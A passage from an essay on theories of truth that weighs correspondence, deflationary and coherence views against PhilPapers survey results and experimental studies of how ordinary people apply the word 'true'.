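| View of truth | 2009 | 2020, comparable departments | Swing | 2020, all respondents |
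|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | 50.8% | 44.4% | −3.4 | 51.4% |
| Deflationary | 24.8% | 23.8% | +1.9 | 24.5% |
| Epistemic | 6.9% | 5.4% | +1.5 | 10.2% |
| Other | 17.5% | 26.4% | | 16.8% |

The last column isn't comparable with 2009. It covers a broader population, counts people who chose more than one view, and leaves out those who skipped the question or didn't know the issue. To compare the two years, PhilPapers uses 100 departments similar to the original 99 and counts only people who chose a single view. Even so, the 2020 form made it easier to give a mixed answer, which lowered the share of all three views. The survey's organisers therefore prefer a measure they call swing, which subtracts the average change across the three views from each view's change. By this measure correspondence lost 3.4 points instead of 6.4. Among people who answered in both years it gained 0.4, so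 the decline probably has more to do with changes in who works in these departments than with people changing their minds.

Support from half the respondents is high for a philosophical theory but low for one that is supposed to be obvious. The survey doesn't measure obviousness directly, though, since a philosopher might find it obvious that true beliefs agree with reality and still doubt that anyone can make a theory of this. Respondents who accepted correspondence also tended to be "heavyweight" realists about what exists (the correlation was 0.5), so some may accept the theory as part of a general outlook rather than because they find it obvious. Those who reject correspondence seldom favor epistemic accounts, whose supporters were outnumbered by deflationists by more than two to one in 2020.

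### The deflationist explanation

Deflationists can explain why correspondence seems obvious without accepting the theory. When Jill says that Jack's story corresponds to the facts, she may mean only that it is true. People do things for Jack's sake without supposing that there are such things as sakes, and "corresponds to the facts" may likewise be an idiom that doesn't name a relation. If so, the claim that true beliefs correspond to the facts seems obvious because it means only that true beliefs are true.

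The equivalence schema accounts for much of what the idiom seems to add:

1. The proposition that the cat is on the mat is true if and only if the cat is on the mat.
2. It is a fact that the cat is on the mat if and only if the cat is on the mat.
3. So the proposition that the cat is on the mat is true if and only if it is a fact that the cat is on the mat.

The first two lines are equally hard to deny, and neither mentions a relation between a proposition and a fact.

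A correspondence theorist will say that this omits the direction of explanation. The proposition is true *because* the cat is on the mat, and not the other way round, whereas "if and only if" works in both directions. Paul Horwich, whose *Truth* (1990) is the best-known defence of deflationism, replies that if the cat is on the mat because she went there to sleep, then this, together with the schema, also explains why the proposition is true. The explanation doesn't work in reverse, since nothing about the proposition helps to explain what the cat did.

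This reply takes the schema for granted, which seems fair for propositions, since a proposition with different truth conditions would be a different proposition. But the same sentence could have had different truth conditions. Asay points out in *Arne Næss's Experiments in Truth* that "Schnee ist weiß" might have meant that seven is even, and it would then have been false although snow was still white. So the sentence is true partly because of what German speakers mean by it. A deflationist can say that a sentence is true when it expresses a true proposition, and leave it to a theory of meaning to explain which proposition it expresses. But that theory will have to explain how "Schnee" came to be about snow, which is much of what Field wanted from a correspondence theory.

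### What we need the word for

Frank Ramsey observed in 1927 that "It is true that Caesar was murdered" means no more than "Caesar was murdered". If we used "true" only in this way, we could do without it.

Jack might say "Everything she said is true" about Jill's evidence in court. If he remembers her evidence, he can repeat it instead. If he wasn't there, he needs the word "true". Without it, he would have to say that if she said that the cat was in the garden, then the cat was in the garden, and if she said that the door was open, then the door was open, and so on for everything she could have said, which nobody could finish. With the word "true", he can say it all at once: for every x, if she said x, then x is true. Someone who learns that Jill said the door was open can then infer from Jack's remark that the door was open, using the schema that the proposition that p is true if and only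 if p. Deflationists think that the word "true" exists for this purpose, and that it can serve it without standing for a property with a hidden nature.

Correspondence theorists complain that a schema is not a general theory. An example is the law that whenever a conjunction is true, both its halves are true. The schema lets us prove this for any particular conjunction, such as "The cat is on the mat and the door is open", but each proof uses only a few instances of the schema, which imply nothing about other conjunctions. Even the complete, infinite list of instances doesn't imply that it covers every proposition. Russell raised the same difficulty about treating a general truth as a long conjunction. Tarski's clause for "and", by contrast, implies the law for a whole language in one step.

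Horwich replies that people who can see how to prove any instance of the law may reasonably accept the law itself. This plausibly explains why we accept it, but it adds a rule that the schema does not contain. Another deflationist might generalise the schema directly: x is true if and only if, for some p, x is the proposition that p, and p. This definition is short and completely general, but "for some p" isn't ordinary English, because p stands in for a sentence and not for a name. The definition is most naturally read aloud as "things are as x says they are", which many correspondence theorists would accept as a statement of their own view. They would then disagree with the deflationist mainly about whether *saying how things are* is a relation that needs explaining.

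Whoever is right about this, deflationism blocks a common argument for the coherence theory. Showing that truth isn't correspondence supports coherence only if truth must consist in *something*, which deflationists deny. Even if every objection to facts succeeded, a deflationist would still say that the proposition that the cat is on the mat is true if and only if the cat is on the mat, and would see no reason to bring in anyone's beliefs. Coherence theorists therefore need a separate argument for coherence.

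### Næss's interviews and questionnaires

In the 1930s the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss noticed that philosophers often stated what ordinary people think about truth without having asked them. He arranged interviews with 300 people who were not professional philosophers. The interviewers knew little about theories of truth, which made them less likely to lead the conversation. They asked for examples of truths and for what all truths have in common. Næss reported in 1938 that every theory philosophers discussed had supporters, but none had a majority. A few people came close to the equivalence schema, saying for example that "it rains now" is true if it actually rains now. When interviewers showed people the formula that "p" is true if p, one objected that it was repetitive and explained nothing.

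Næss concluded that there is no common-sense theory of truth and that people mean different things by the word. Asay accepts the first conclusion but not the second. People can share a concept and have different theories about what it applies to. If different theories always meant different concepts, deflationists and correspondence theorists could not have spent the past century disagreeing, since they would have been discussing different things. Some of the interviewees may have had no theory before the interviews, since Næss had never heard a non-philosopher define truth without being pressed.

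In 1953 Næss tried a less direct method, asking 129 students at the University of Oslo which sentences made the same assertion. They were to treat two sentences as making different assertions if they could imagine circumstances in which they would accept one as warranted and reject the other.

| Plain sentence | Same assertion as "It is true that ..." | "True" version makes the same assertion as the "perfectly certain" version |
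|---|---|---|
| There is at least one copy of the Bible in the University Library | 87% | 91% |
| There is no copy of the Bible in the University Library | 75% | 7% |
| It will be raining on May 17 | 81% | 91% |
| It will not be raining on May 17 | 69% | 8% |
| A wave theory of light | 85% | 87% |
| Darwin's selection theory | 44% | 87% |

The students seem to treat "true" and "perfectly certain" as synonyms in the positive sentences, but almost none of them thought "not true" and "not perfectly certain" meant the same, as they would if the positive terms were synonyms. Asay infers that the students were judging when they would be prepared to *assert* each sentence. Someone who asserts only what is perfectly certain will be ready to say "It is true that it will rain" exactly when they are ready to say "It is perfectly certain that it will rain". The wording of the instructions, which was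 about warrant, made this more likely. So the first column shows that people are usually ready to assert a sentence when they are ready to call it true, as we would expect on any theory of truth.

Robert Barnard and Joseph Ulatowski took the low figure for Darwin's theory as evidence that people treat truth differently in different subjects, which would favour some form of pluralism. Asay attributes the low figure to the question's wording. Students had to imagine a formulation of the theory and compare it with "Darwin's selection theory is true", so some may have imagined a description of the theory instead of a claim that species evolve by natural selection. Næss himself called the wording unfortunate. When Barnard and Ulatowski wrote out a formulation in their own version of the study, 80.9% found the two sentences equivalent, compared with 94.2% for the sentence about the Bible.

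### When the evidence and the facts disagree

In more recent experiments, people apply the word "true" to a particular case. Reuter and Brun (2022), in *Empirical Studies on Truth and the Project of Re-engineering Truth*, told participants about Maria, a collector who says that she has a 1990 Rolex in her safe. She bought it years ago, but a burglar has stolen it without her knowledge. In another story, Jill told Robert she would go to a party, so he says that she is there, but she has changed her plans. Each of the 91 participants read one story and either judged the speaker's claim true or false or answered "not sure".

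A second study, with 94 participants, reversed the stories. Robert forgets that Jill told him she wouldn't go to the party. He says that she is there, and she is. Maria forgets that she ever bought the watch and says that it isn't in her safe. She is right, because the burglar has taken it.

| Story | Called "true" when it fitted the evidence but not the facts | Called "true" when it fitted the facts but not the evidence |
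|---|---|---|
| Robert and the party | 59.6% | 65.2% |
| Maria and the watch | 56.8% | 35.4% |

If everyone judged by the facts, the first column would be close to zero and the second close to 100%. Reuter and Brun conclude that "true" is ambiguous and can mean either correspondence with reality or coherence with the speaker's other beliefs. The low figure for Maria in the second column is the hardest to interpret. Some participants may have called her answer false because they took her to be denying that she owned such a watch.

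Participants may have answered an easier question, such as whether Maria was honest or had good reason for what she said. Reuter and Brun tested this with 137 new participants and the original story about the watch. When asked only about truth, 71.1% called Maria's answer true. A second group was first asked whether she had answered to the best of her knowledge, which gave people a chance to say that she wasn't lying, and 51.1% then called her answer true. In a third group, asked whether her answer was "correct", 44.7% said yes. Of 31 people who called her answer true when asked only about truth, six mentioned lying, deception or truthfulness in explaining why. Confusion with honesty therefore seems to account for some of these answers but not all.

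It is harder to rule out that participants confused truth with justification. One explained that the answer was "true based on the information she had at the time", which is also how someone would explain that it was *justified*. These answers also don't support the coherence theory as philosophers defend it, since Young's specified set draws on everyone's beliefs, including the burglar's belief that he has the watch. An epistemic account such as Putnam's doesn't make Maria's answer true either, because anyone well placed to judge it would look in the safe.

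The split might also mean that some people always judge by the facts and others always by the evidence. Reuter examined this in 2024 by giving the same people two stories. One was about a party. In the other, Jennifer tells a friend the chemical formula of sugar, which she has from her father, and learns in class that it is wrong. (The formula that the story presents as correct is wrong too, but few participants can have noticed.)

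| Language | Participants | Called the party answer true | Called the sugar answer true |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79 | 46.8% | 12.7% |
| German | 80 | 51.3% | 12.5% |
| Mandarin | 79 | 72.2% | 30.4% |

In English, 36.7% of participants called the party answer true and the sugar answer false, and the German and Mandarin results were similar. Many people therefore apply "true" in both ways. Reuter suggests that they judge by the facts when the subject is scientific or when more is at stake. But people are also better authorities on their own plans than Jennifer's father is on chemistry, so participants may just have thought that the party answer had better support, which would fit the view that they were judging justification.

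### Six ways of asking

Ricciardi and Reuter, in *Truth and Perspective*, suspected that the wording of the question mattered. They used two stories, one of them about a party. In the other, Joe has told Sally that he will have an interview in Boston, so she says he is there, but the interview has been cancelled. Ricciardi and Reuter recruited 481 people and excluded 46 who failed a control question. The remaining 435 all knew where the missing person was and agreed that the speaker's answer was justified. Each responded to one of six questions about whether that answer was true.

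| Question, as applied to Sally | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Did Sally speak in a true way about the subject matter? | 90% |
| Has Sally said the truth? | 74% |
| Is Sally's answer true? | 41% |
| Is it true what Sally said? | 40% |
| Is the statement enclosed within quotation marks true? | 17% |
| Is it true that Joe is in Boston? | 3% |

The more a question drew attention to Sally and away from her claim, the more people said "yes". Of those who said "yes", 76% reported that they had taken Sally's point of view, compared with 16% of those who said "no". They also rated her honesty as more important, at an average of 3.65 out of 5 compared with 2.81.

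Ricciardi and Reuter consider four explanations. "True" may have two senses, or a single sense that always involves somebody's perspective. People may add "based on what she knew" because of how the question is worded, perhaps to be kind to an honest speaker. Or they may confuse "true" with "truthful". One could test this last explanation in a language that has no separate word for "truthful". Reuter and Brun's result for "correct" already counts against it, because "correct" doesn't resemble any word for "honest". On the other hand, one can sensibly ask "Is Sally's answer honest?" but not "Is it honest that Joe is in Boston?", and the "yes" answers almost disappear when the question about truth has the second wording.

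Later work suggests that some people do connect truth with honesty. Reason's *The Surprising Divide Over What Counts as True* (2026) describes a study in the journal *Cognition* in which only just over half of the participants called an answer like Maria's false. The researchers also asked 200 people how similar truth is to other concepts, and many linked it with fact and reality, but also with justification and honesty.

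People may also call something true for reasons that have little to do with whether it is. In *Intuitive Theories of Truth* (February 2026), Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues proposed that psychologists study separately how people decide whether a statement could be true, whether it is true, and whether to assert it as true. They cite an experiment in which people knew exactly how accurate a statement was, but judged its truth differently depending on whether its source meant to inform or to deceive. People may be reluctant to endorse a deceiver even when the deceiver is right. Similarly, someone may hesitate to call Maria's answer "false" because that sounds like criticizing her.

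### From the word to the nature of truth

Oktar and colleagues treat the philosophical theories as hypotheses about psychology. If people hold a correspondence theory, they should compare statements with the world, and if they hold a coherence theory, they should compare them with what they already believe. These predictions are about how people test for truth, and those tests may be poor. For example, hearing a claim repeatedly affects whether people judge it true, but nobody thinks repetition makes it true. Asay therefore distinguishes the word "true" and people's theories about truth from the property that true claims share.

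A correspondence theorist can use this distinction to dismiss the 40% who say that what Sally said is true. But if popular opinion is a poor guide to the nature of truth, the theory's obviousness is not much of an argument for it either.

Deflationists can't so easily ignore how people use the word "true", because they claim that our acceptance of the equivalence schema explains that use. Someone who agrees that Sally said that Joe is in Boston, and that what she said is true, but denies that Joe is in Boston does not seem to follow the schema. A deflationist can say that such people are using "true" in another sense. The 3% result supports this, because when people were asked simply whether it was true that Joe was in Boston, nearly everyone answered as they would have if asked whether he was in Boston.

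That result doesn't refute coherence theories. Readers know how the story ends, so the claim conflicts with their own beliefs as well as with the facts, which is why Reuter and Brun had decided against asking such a question. The result also can't help us choose between correspondence and deflationism. Both imply the schema, so they have the same implications for Sally, Maria and any other possible case. To choose between them, we would have to ask whether correspondence explains anything that the schema does not, such as why the man who followed the cow-path found the house.
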